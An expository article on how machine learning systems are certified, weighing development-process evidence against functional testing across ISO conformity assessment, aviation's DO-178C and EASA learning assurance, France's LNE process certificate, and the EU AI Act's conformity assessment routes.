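# Certifying machine learning systems: evidence from the development process and evidence from testing the result

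## What certification certifies, and why learned systems make it harder

Certification is a formal statement, usually by an independent body, that something meets stated requirements. Certifiers issue these statements about lifts, welders, organic farms and software, and in recent years about machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. They can examine how people built and documented a machine learning system, or measure how well the finished system works on the inputs it will receive. Engineers, accreditation officials and lawyers disagree about how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. They disagree partly about machine learning and partly about the much older question of what a certificate covers.

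### Who assesses, and what they assess

Certification is a form of conformity assessment. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for the field, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that an object meets specified requirements. A specified requirement is any need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a technical specification. An assessment may also show that the object does not meet the requirements.

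Conformity assessment distinguishes three kinds of assessor by their interest in the outcome. The first party is the provider of the object, the second is a customer or someone else with a user's interest in it, and the third is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first party. When a provider attests to its own product, the result is a declaration, and only a third party's attestation is a certification. Accreditation bodies assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial. ISO's name appears on many certificates, but ISO does not issue them, and its public web page *Conformity assessment* refers enquirers to outside certification bodies.

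People use "certification" more loosely than the ISO/IEC definitions do. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) describe how they rebuilt a facial emotion recogniser from an art installation and assessed it themselves against a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, this was a first-party assessment. Who does the assessment matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act lets some providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and requires others to use an outside body.

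An assessment can cover a product, process, service, dataset, person or organisation, and the appropriate methods depend on which it covers. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, as a blood test does. An inspector examines an object and judges whether it conforms, sometimes on professional judgement alone. Auditors gather information and compare it with the requirements, usually to assess a management system. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body match these methods to the parts of an AI system. They assign audits to the organisation, inspection or testing to the dataset, and inspection, validation or testing to the model. For the system as a whole, they foresee product certification, which can draw on all of these methods and continues with surveillance after the certificate is issued.

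It is easy to mistake a certificate for one thing for a certificate for another. For example, a food factory can be certified to ISO 22000, the international standard for food safety management. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, a leaflet from ISO and IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, states that this certificate covers the organisation's management system and not its products. Many shoppers would take it to mean that somebody has certified the food, but the factory may still have to recall a product. Similarly, a good test result for a product does not show that the factory is well managed. A laboratory may find a jar of hazelnut spread free of salmonella even though the factory that filled it keeps no record of its hazards, and the result for that jar is a poor guide to next month's production. IAF and ISO think the management certificate should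 give confidence in the organisation's ability to provide safe food consistently, but it does not establish that any particular jar is safe.

Management certificates are common. According to *ISO 9001:2026*, an announcement by the American standards institute ANSI, more than a million organisations in 189 countries use ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management systems. A quality management system is an organisation's documented procedures for controlling how it designs, tests, releases and monitors its products. Artificial intelligence has had a counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, since December 2023. Autischer and colleagues stress that it is a standard for managing an organisation's AI work and contains no technical specification for any individual system. When a company holds this certificate, an auditor has examined how it runs its affairs but has not certified what it sells, as with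 the hazelnut factory.

### How a learned function comes about

Suppose the same factory wants to use a camera to pick out mouldy nuts. Nobody can write down what mould looks like on every variety and in every light, so the developers collect photographs and have people label each one "sound" or "mouldy". These labelled photographs are the training data. The sorting program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks have millions or billions of them.

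Training sets the network's weights. The network computes labels for a small batch of photographs, a loss function measures how far these are from the labels people gave, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. These steps repeat over many passes through the data. The usual algorithm is a variant of stochastic gradient descent, according to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners. The loss is often a stand-in for what the user wants. In the standard example, given in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), developers minimise cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the model assigns to the right label, while the application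 requires accuracy, the share of right answers.

A good score on the training photographs proves little, because a network with enough weights can fit them almost one by one. The factory needs generalisation, meaning good performance on nuts that played no part in training. Schweighofer and colleagues express the target as the risk of a model *f*, its expected loss over everything it will encounter:

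R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here *x* is an input (a photograph), *y* the correct answer, *L* the loss, *p(x)* the probability of encountering that photograph, and *p(y | x)* the probability that *y* is the right answer for it. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the probability of an error. We can't compute R(f) exactly because we don't know the probabilities, but we can estimate it by averaging the loss over *n* photographs that the developers kept out of training. If the network mislabels 30 photographs out of 1,000, the estimate is 3 per cent.

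The estimate holds for future nuts only if the test photographs and future ones are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Independence fails if the 1,000 photographs show only fifty nuts, twenty times each, because the result for one picture of a nut then largely determines the results for the other nineteen. Identical distribution fails if the test nuts all come from one orchard and the factory buys from forty. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, TÜV AUSTRIA's first white paper on the subject, explain in everyday terms that training data and future data should come from the same unchanging real-world process. They also warn of a simpler mistake, reporting the score on the training data as the test score. Inexperienced teams easily make such errors, and an outsider may struggle to detect them later.

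### What a reviewer can trace

The factory must also reject underweight packets, which doesn't require machine learning. The specification requires at least 495 grams, the programmer writes a line that rejects anything lighter, and a reviewer can point to both the requirement and the line. Safety-critical industries have built certification regimes that rely on this kind of check. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the evidence that DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, demands: records of reviews, analyses and tests; evidence about the process; and traceability data, which link each requirement to the code that implements it. Each document must support the objective the applicant cites it for, pass review by someone other than its author, and be consistent with the rest of the file.

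Reviewers can learn much about what code of this kind will do by reading it and examining how it was developed, though tests are still necessary. In classical development, according to Nessler and colleagues, people design the function with a clear formal goal in mind and are responsible for its correctness, which in the ideal case they can prove at some level of abstraction.

A reviewer with access to the mould detector can read all its weights and follow the arithmetic from pixel to label, but will find no line that corresponds to "reject mouldy nuts". The reviewer could check every multiplication and still not know whether the detector recognises grey mould on dark nuts. Winter and colleagues insist that neural networks are "white boxes" because their arithmetic can be inspected, while Kuch and Kirmes call them black boxes because their behaviour is hard to predict. The two descriptions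 conflict less than they seem to, since Winter and colleagues concede that the number of operations makes it very difficult or even impossible for a person to understand the process as a whole.

Reviewing the training code does not help enough either. Even if that code is short, conventional and free of errors, its correctness ensures only that the optimisation ran as designed. Nessler and colleagues argue that optimisation does not guarantee that the resulting function will meet expectations in a given application. The outcome is usually predictable for a function with two or three parameters, but with millions the process becomes what they call pseudo-chaotic, meaning that a slight change in the settings or in the starting values of the weights can lead to a very different final model. Among three or four inputs on which the model works, there may be another on which it fails. They add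 in a footnote that most of these different models nevertheless reach very similar overall performance. If repeated runs of one procedure end near the same average score, the procedure does provide some information about the result, though less about which inputs the next model will get wrong.

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* that traditional software certification has no place for training data, and that including it would be comparable to evaluating the programmer's experience and skills. Certifiers of ordinary software could ignore the programmer's education because they could read the program. The old methods fit learned functions badly because much of what a programmer would have contributed is in the training data.

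The contrast does not apply to every part of a system or to every learned model. The conveyor belt, user interface and alarm around the mould detector run on ordinary code, and Nessler and colleagues consider the established procedures for those parts equally important to the trustworthiness of the whole system. Some learned models are simple enough to analyse directly.

### Process evidence and functional evidence

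Reviewing the work and knowing the result thus come apart, and it is useful to have a name for the evidence that belongs to each. Process evidence is evidence about how people built and managed a system: records, procedures, staff competence, reviews, audits. Functional evidence comes from measuring what the finished system does on inputs from its domain of use. (In DO-178C "process evidence" is the name of one category among five. In the wider sense used for machine learning, review records and traceability data fall under it too.)

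| Item | Kind | What a certifier can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of staff qualifications | Process | Whether competent people did the work |
| Data-labelling procedure | Process | How labellers should settle doubtful cases |
| Training log | Process | Which data and settings produced the model, and how the loss fell |
| Error rate on fresh random samples | Functional | How often the finished model fails on such inputs |
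| Test report | Both | The measured result, and how the testers chose and guarded the samples |
| Log of failures in use | Both | Which failures somebody noticed, and what the provider did about them |

A training log counts as process evidence even though it is full of measurements, because they were taken on an unfinished model using data it was learning from. A test report that gives an error rate of 3 per cent is functional evidence, but a reader cannot tell from that figure whether information about the test samples influenced training. Nessler and colleagues require that no such information reach the training process, whether through correlations with the training data or through "any knowledge in the heads of the involved engineers". A certifier who did not draw the samples can check this only from records of who had access to what, and when. Even those who value functional evidence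 most therefore need a little process evidence to support it.

A measurement can also be accurate and still mislead. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) uses the Volkswagen emissions case as its example of records that did not match the product. The company's records were consistent with one another, but its cars carried software that detected the official test and ran the full emissions controls only during it. This software was written by hand rather than learned, and the mismatch was deliberate. Neither the records nor the measurements revealed the deception, because the readings were accurate for the test but did not reflect emissions on the road.

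Anisetti and colleagues use both kinds of evidence in a worked example, a malware detector that must withstand attackers who disguise their programs. They first searched the training data for samples planted to corrupt the model and found none. They then inspected the training code and found that the developers had used neither of two techniques that harden a model against such attacks. Finally, they attacked the detector itself. It needed to catch more than 95% of malicious programs (a recall above 0.95), and it caught none. An assessor with only the data check would have passed it. The code inspection did point to the failure, and Anisetti and colleagues value it for explaining the score. This is a single example built to demonstrate a certification scheme, so it doesn't show how often the two kinds of evidence agree.

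Tests can also expose faults in the documentation. In the first round of their assessment, Autischer and colleagues found that the data for the emotion recogniser contained too little information on race and age to judge fairness. Technical testing during the repairs revealed further shortcomings in the documentation, the test procedures and the consistency of the model's performance.

Kuch and Kirmes give priority to process evidence and regard certified management systems as "the only trust anchor available" for complex models. Nessler and colleagues and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) instead give priority to statistical tests of the finished system. Anisetti and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence, basing a certificate on the data, the training process and the model's behaviour.

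## The case for assessing the development process

LNE, France's national laboratory for metrology and testing, had evaluated more than 950 AI systems by 2023. Yet when it created a certificate for machine learning, it chose to certify how companies develop their systems rather than the systems themselves. In *AI Processes Certification*, Delaborde (2023), who heads AI evaluation at the laboratory, attributes this choice partly to three obstacles to certifying products: differences between sectors, the cost of testing, and the test methods. Aerospace and the CE marking of medical devices are precedents for building trust by controlling processes. Other arguments for process evidence don't depend on the cost of testing.

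### What testing leaves uncovered

A test covers the inputs and quantities that somebody thought to include. Suppose the hazelnut factory's supplier also handles peanuts, and a few of them reach the belt. The mould detector labels every nut "sound" or "mouldy", so a clean peanut passes as sound. If the test photographs show only hazelnuts, the error rate may be very low even though the factory endangers customers with a peanut allergy. Nobody could detect the problem from the error rate, but someone reviewing the risk analysis might notice that it omits peanuts.

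Poisoned training data can be just as hard to detect by testing. An attacker could add photographs of mouldy nuts with a small blue dot, all labelled "sound", to teach the network to pass any nut with a blue dot while treating other nuts normally. A random sample from the belt would contain no blue dots, so the network would still test well. Records of where each photograph came from and who altered it could help an auditor find the tampering, though an attacker with access to the photographs may also have access to the records.

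Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so no manufacturer can test for long enough to confirm this rate before the aircraft enters service. Supporters of process evidence conclude that confidence in meeting it must come from how carefully people specified, built and checked the system. Testing does have this limit, but supporters still need evidence that careful work achieves the required rate.

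Records also let investigators trace a failure and establish who was responsible for it. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, applicants should keep the collected data, the datasets used for the final model and the tools that transformed them under version control, and should be able to reproduce every operation on the data. If a factory's mould detector starts to pass grey mould, a test report would show only that failure. With such records, an investigator can also find out whether the photographs lacked grey mould, the labellers misjudged it, or somebody discarded pictures of it as outliers.

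Finally, a test result applies only to the version tested. When the factory retrains its detector on the new harvest, last year's error rate of 3 per cent describes weights it no longer uses. A certifier who has approved the company's procedure for retraining, testing and releasing models has some grounds for trusting the new version too. This argument is strongest when the process includes testing each new version before release.

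### How aviation grades its demands

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the most developed regime of this kind. Engineers first analyse what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst effect determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives its developers must meet. For some objectives, somebody other than the author must check the work.

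| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Each condition's own effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as much smaller safety margins | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
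| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C, where developers must also account for the detailed design and source code, not just the overall requirements. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but many more of its objectives need an independent check.

The factory's packing line illustrates the last column. Suppose its program rejects a packet that is underweight or has an open seal. Two tests would satisfy Level B. In one, the program accepts a good packet, and in the other it rejects an underweight packet with a closed seal. These tests produce both outcomes, but neither includes an open seal. At Level A the testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so they also need to test a packet of full weight with an open seal.

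DO-178C requires a great deal of testing, but it assigns no failure rate to the software. A developer who completes Level A has not shown by measurement that the software fails at most once in a billion hours. Regulators still accept meeting Level A's 71 objectives as sufficient grounds for relying on the software where a failure would be catastrophic.

These demands are much less useful for a neural network. The program that runs it consists largely of loops of multiplication and addition, so one photograph may exercise nearly every statement. A reviewer would learn nothing about mould from full coverage of that code. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing aviation standards are inadequate because the basis of development has shifted from requirements to data. *On the Applicability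 of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that the workflow also differs, since DO-178C takes a project through documented phases, whereas machine learning developers repeatedly go back to change the data and retrain.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA proposes "learning assurance" to fill this gap. It defines this as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and generalise and withstand disturbances well enough. Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, down from the requirements to the code and up again through the tests. EASA draws it as a W because developers verify the model after training and again after installing it on its final hardware.

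The applicant begins with a concept of operations, which states who will use the system, for what tasks, and how person and machine divide the work. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, this would include what the pilot does when the system stops detecting the runway in fog. Werner and colleagues want the descriptions to include scenarios outside the conditions the system is designed for. The concept of operations also defines the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system will work.

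The applicant derives the operational design domain, or ODD, from this. Carmakers use the term for the operating conditions of the whole system, but EASA uses it only for those of the learned component. The ODD lists parameters and their permitted ranges. Some parameters, such as altitude and weather, come from the operational domain, and others, such as camera blur caused by vibration, come from the sensor. The ranges may be narrower than those for the system, for example if the model performs adequately only in better weather. Specialists then check that the list is correct and complete. EASA sets these objectives but does not prescribe how to meet them, and Werner and colleagues developed their framework because they found too little guidance on defining an ODD. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables, and produced a more detailed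 ODD than others had written for the same task.

In the next stage, data management, developers write requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling and coverage of the ODD, then collect, label and clean the data to meet them. They divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models during development, and a test set that they hold back. In safety-related applications, no item in the test set may also appear in the other two, though EASA is willing to consider some overlap for less critical uses.

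The data must also be complete and representative. To check completeness, developers can divide the ODD into cells, each combining one range of altitude, one range of brightness, and so on, and count the examples in each cell. This quickly becomes difficult, because ten parameters with five ranges each give almost ten million cells. To check that the data are representative, developers can compare the distribution of a parameter such as brightness in the dataset with the distribution expected in use. EASA warns that such parameters may describe images too shallowly, since nobody can codify every possible background.

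During training, applicants record the model's architecture, the loss function, the settings and the training curves. They must show that training is reproducible and analyse how sensitive the result is to changes in the data or the random starting values. These requirements address Nessler and colleagues' worry that small changes in training can produce very different models.

EASA also wants a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. One classical bound has this form:

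G < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

Here *G* is the gap between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in operation, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, *d*, measures the flexibility of the model family. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the family can label in every possible way. If *d* is one million, *N* is ten million and *δ* is 5 per cent, the bound is about 0.55, so a model with a 1 per cent error rate in training could have an error rate of 56 per cent in operation. The developers would need more than 120 billion examples to bring the bound below one percentage point.

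EASA accepts that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, applicants can instead derive a bound from the test results, which does not depend on model complexity but requires a large test set. This part of the scheme relies on functional evidence because the theoretical bounds are not yet adequate for assurance.

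Developers then verify the trained model. They measure its performance on the test set and check the generalisation bound against the same data. They pass the performance result to the safety assessment, where engineers judge how failures would affect the aircraft. Further tests cover noisy sensor readings, rare conditions at the edges of the ODD, inputs outside it, and inputs chosen to make the model fail. If developers change the data or settings because of poor results, they may need a new test set, because they could otherwise tune the model to the old one. The development log should therefore record how often they made such changes.

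Engineers change a trained model before it is installed on an aircraft. They remove the parts needed only for training, convert the rest to another format, perhaps change the precision of the arithmetic, and compile it for the aircraft's hardware. Any of these steps could change the outputs, so applicants must show that the conversion has preserved the model's properties, measure performance on the test set again, and test the component on its target hardware with the sensors connected.

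Learning assurance thus combines the two kinds of evidence. An applicant would need both a system that reaches the specified level of performance and records of where the data came from, and strength in one would not make up for failure in the other.

EASA will initially not accept learned components at the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, because experience is limited and some methods of showing compliance are not yet available. This weakens the argument from very rare failures, because the one-in-a-billion target applies to catastrophic failures, which belong to Level A, and EASA is not yet willing to rely on learning assurance there. The scheme also excludes models that continue to learn in service. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concluded that no single method suffices at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during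 operation and restrictions on the system's architecture each meet only some of the certification objectives.

### The status of the guidance and the joint standard

EASA's 2024 concept paper is not binding and describes itself as a first set of usable objectives. In June 2026, the agency opened a consultation on a proposed third issue (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*). The new text extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and the agency still called the text a proposal in a paper for a September conference (EASA, 2026, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*).

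EASA has separately begun formal rulemaking. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. EASA's September 2026 account of its work mentions only the first proposal.

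Applicants will also need an industry standard that explains how to do the work. The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International have been writing one jointly since 2019, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), it too follows a W-shaped lifecycle and reuses much of DO-178C and its hardware equivalent, DO-254. Its developers expect EASA to recognise it as a means of compliance, so applicants could follow it to show that they meet the rules.

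The standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with target dates of 31 December for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases. Aviation therefore has a detailed scheme for learned components but no finished standard that would let a certifier apply it.

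### What MLEAP found about data and generalisation

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its hardest objectives. Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried it out, and *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024) reports the findings. The researchers worked on three aviation tasks. The first was to transcribe air traffic controllers' speech with at most 10 per cent of words wrong, and the second was to find damage on aircraft with 95 per cent accuracy. For the third, they analysed networks trained to reproduce the lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for drones.

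The researchers reviewed more than 80 references, including academic methods and industrial tools, to find out how developers might show that a dataset is complete and representative. They identified over fifteen factors that affect how this can be shown. They then tested the most promising methods on small practice datasets, on larger familiar ones, and finally on data from the aviation tasks. Few methods failed outright on tables and images, but the experiments on speech data produced nothing helpful.

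No method could isolate even a subset of the factors. The MLEAP Consortium found that all the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need careful expert analysis. It recommends using the ODD to specify what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps and biases in the data. A statement that a dataset is complete is therefore an expert judgement supported by counts and plots. Some of that support comes from running the model, so even the documentation of the data depends partly on functional evidence.

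Some theoretical measures based on the size of a model's weights correlated negatively with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them might choose the worse of two models. The consortium also lists common mistakes in development, including badly divided datasets, unsuitable training objectives and poorly chosen performance measures. An experienced reviewer could find many of these mistakes in good records, which is a reason to keep and examine such records. The reviewer would have more trouble judging whether the data are complete, for which the project found no decisive check.

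### What LNE's certificate states

LNE's scheme is much simpler than EASA's and is already in use. It is voluntary and open to companies in any sector that develop systems using machine learning. LNE drew up the requirements with a working group it formed in 2020, and the first audits followed in September 2021.

Auditors examine four processes. In design, the company turns a customer's needs into specifications, analyses the risks and agrees acceptance criteria with the customer. In development, it controls the quality of its data and the training of the model. Evaluation requires a documented protocol, tests in real operating conditions, and separation between developers and evaluators. Maintenance covers the system after deployment. Delaborde explains that LNE sets objectives for this work but does not impose technical solutions.

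The company must also give customers a product sheet with the system's intended use, operating domain, performance and risks. Auditors visit the company before LNE's committee decides on the certificate, return after 12 and 24 months, and conduct a renewal audit every three years.

According to Delaborde, the scheme establishes that a company has designed its product correctly, and is "not meant to certify the AI product itself". LNE's web page *Certification of processes for AI* likewise says that the standard sets no requirements for the AI function, as these would depend on its use. When LNE issued its first certificate, to the consultancy Axionable, the trade publication ActuIA reported that the laboratory "verifies the way things are done, not the results obtained". If one company agrees with its customer on an accuracy of 80 per cent and another agrees on 99 per cent, both can hold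 the same certificate, provided they specify, test and document their systems properly. A buyer who wants to know the accuracy has to consult the product sheet.

LNE's marketing claims more than an audit of processes can support. The same LNE page says the certification responds to developers' need to "guarantee the performance of their algorithms or systems". LNE's French brochure, *Certification de processus pour l'intelligence artificielle*, says certified companies can assure customers that they meet their criteria for performance and security. An audit of processes can show only that a company has a sound procedure for agreeing such criteria and testing against them. Certified companies can miss the difference too. In a testimonial on LNE's page, a manager at the road builder Colas says that "certifying our Infracare solution" reassured potential clients. According to Delaborde, LNE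 certified the processes behind Infracare, not Infracare itself.

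## What the EU AI Act asks a certifier to check

LNE's certificate is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires conformity assessment for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer.

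Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as identifying people by their faces, sorting job applications and marking exams. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. General-purpose models have separate rules.

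The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Older papers give the original date, 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before then and postponed the start. Nobody has yet had to certify a system under these rules, so the dispute about what they achieve is still about their wording.

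### What providers must show

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the Act provision by provision, including Article 9 on risk management, *Article 10* on data, *Article 15* on accuracy, *Article 17* on quality management and *Annex IV* on technical documentation. The duties call for different kinds of evidence:

| Provision | What the provider must do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
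| Article 9 | Manage risks, and test the system against thresholds fixed beforehand | Both |
| Article 10 | Control how people collect, label and clean data, and use representative datasets | Process |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Document the development and the test results | Both |
| Article 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Both |
| Article 13 | Give deployers instructions for use | Both |
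| Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Mainly process |
| Article 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Mainly functional |
| Article 17 | Run a documented quality management system | Process |

Some of these entries are debatable. An auditor who counts the age groups in a dataset is measuring the data, not the behavior of the finished system. Under Article 14, a provider can document a stop button and a training course for operators, but only an experiment with operators would show whether they notice wrong outputs. Article 15 is mostly about performance, but it also calls for measures against poisoned training data, and testing on a random sample can easily miss the effects of poisoning.

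Article 17 is the clearest example of process evidence. It lists thirteen aspects that a quality management system must cover, including design control, data management, record-keeping, the reporting of serious incidents and the responsibilities of managers. Another is testing, for which the provider must set out which tests it carries out before, during and after development, and how often. A certifier can use this to check that the provider has a testing procedure, but must look elsewhere for the results.

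The results belong in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the methods of development, the design choices and the assumptions behind them, and the origin, labelling and cleaning of the data. It also requires the testing procedures, the metrics, and "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The provider must state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom it is intended to be used, and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate.

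That last item, the provider's defence of its metric, is useful because a true figure can mislead. Suppose a football stadium uses face recognition to find ten banned supporters in a crowd of 20,000. If the system wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other spectators, the provider could truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 99 per cent, but the stewards would stop about 200 innocent people to find at most ten banned ones. A certifier who reads the defence can ask why the provider did not report the share of alarms that are false.

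The European Parliament and Council let small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies complete a simplified documentation form, which outside assessors must accept. They also let all small and medium-sized companies set up a quality management system in a simplified way, which had been limited to microenterprises. A certifier may therefore have less process evidence about a small company's system, but must hold it to the same accuracy requirement as any other.

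### Requirements without numbers

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but sets no minimum figure. Providers must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The preamble gives a certifier a little more help. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, a law firm's reproduction of the passage, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and to "the generally acknowledged state of the art". If competing products reach 99 per cent on a task and one provider declares 80, that provider has to explain the gap. But the state of the art depends on how other products perform, so a bad product can match it if they all perform badly. The certifier would then have to argue from the intended purpose alone that none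 of them is accurate enough.

Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to a minimum performance requirement, which is a threshold derived from a risk analysis that the system must be shown to meet. Providers must test their systems before marketing them, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Fixing the threshold in advance stops a provider from choosing one that its system has already passed. However, the provider still picks the number, and Article 9 does not specify how certain the result must be. Suppose the maker of a program that sorts job applications decides that the program may reject at most 5 per cent of suitable candidates. In a test on 100 suitable candidates, the program rejects four. The measured rate is below the threshold, but with so few candidates the true rate could plausibly be almost 10 per cent.

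Article 10 is equally unspecific about data. Training, validation and test datasets must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people the system is meant for. They must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting of use as far as the intended purpose requires. Article 10 sets no minimum size, gives no way to decide when a dataset is representative enough, and doesn't require random sampling, even for the test data.

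If the test cases are not sampled randomly, the error rate measured on them may not hold in use. The maker of the job program could hand-pick 2,000 test applications that match the working population in age and sex. Many people would call this set representative, but it may leave out the handwritten, badly scanned or oddly formatted applications on which the program fails. Formulas for sampling error would not correct for this omission.

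Article 10 also allows a combination of datasets to have the required properties, even if no single dataset has them. Read literally, this would let a provider train on applications from the whole country and test on those from one city, since the two sets together cover the country. The test result would hold only for the city. A certifier could object under Article 9, which requires tests to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, but would need to know enough statistics to do so. Nessler and colleagues had complained that the draft Act lacked functional guarantees, and the adopted text leaves much of the work of establishing them to the provider and the certifier.

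### Internal control or a notified body

Who applies these requirements depends on the use. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two routes for the systems in Annex III.

Under internal control, described in Annex VI, the provider itself verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that development and monitoring match that documentation. No outsider takes part, so the result is a declaration rather than a certification. Internal control is the only route for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, so the maker of the job program would assess itself.

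The other route, in Annex VII, involves a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments under EU law. This route matters mainly for biometric systems such as the stadium's face recognition. A provider of such a system may choose either route if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

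The Commission can later move other uses to the second route, but it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have capacity for more assessments.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, find a second weakness in internal control, besides the lack of an outside assessor. Internal control requires only one check of the quality management system, whereas a notified body must return to check it again. They consider this serious because it takes time to see whether a company follows its own procedures, and because a system's performance can deteriorate as it learns or as people respond to it.

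### When the notified body looks beyond the documents

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives a notified body several ways to examine more than documents, each with its own condition. Critics could still accuse the Act of certifying only paperwork, and the name of the certificate that the body issues, a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", seems to support them.

| What the notified body can do | When |
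|---|---|
| See the full training, validation and test datasets, if appropriate by remote access | Where relevant, and only as far as its tasks require |
| Make the provider supply more evidence or run more tests | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Run adequate tests itself | When the provider's tests do not satisfy it; it is then obliged to, "as appropriate" |
| Examine the model, including its parameters | When necessary, on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
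| Visit the places where the provider designs, develops and tests systems | As part of its surveillance of the quality management system |
| Test a certified system again | During its periodic audits, if it chooses |

A notified body that finds the provider's test reports satisfactory can therefore issue the certificate without running the system, and the criticism is correct to that extent. It is overstated if it means that the body has to take the reports on trust, because the body can demand better tests and must run its own if it is still not satisfied.

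Annex VII does not define an adequate test, which leaves much to the assessor's judgement. In the stadium case, suppose the provider reports that its system wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 5,000 test faces. An assessor with access to the datasets could search for people who appear in both the training and the test photographs. This overlap, a form of data leakage, could make the error rate lower in the test than at the turnstiles. The assessor could also check whether the test photographs include faces in hats and scarves, under floodlights and in rain. Faults like these would be good grounds for ordering a new test, but an assessor who didn't think to look for them could approve the report.

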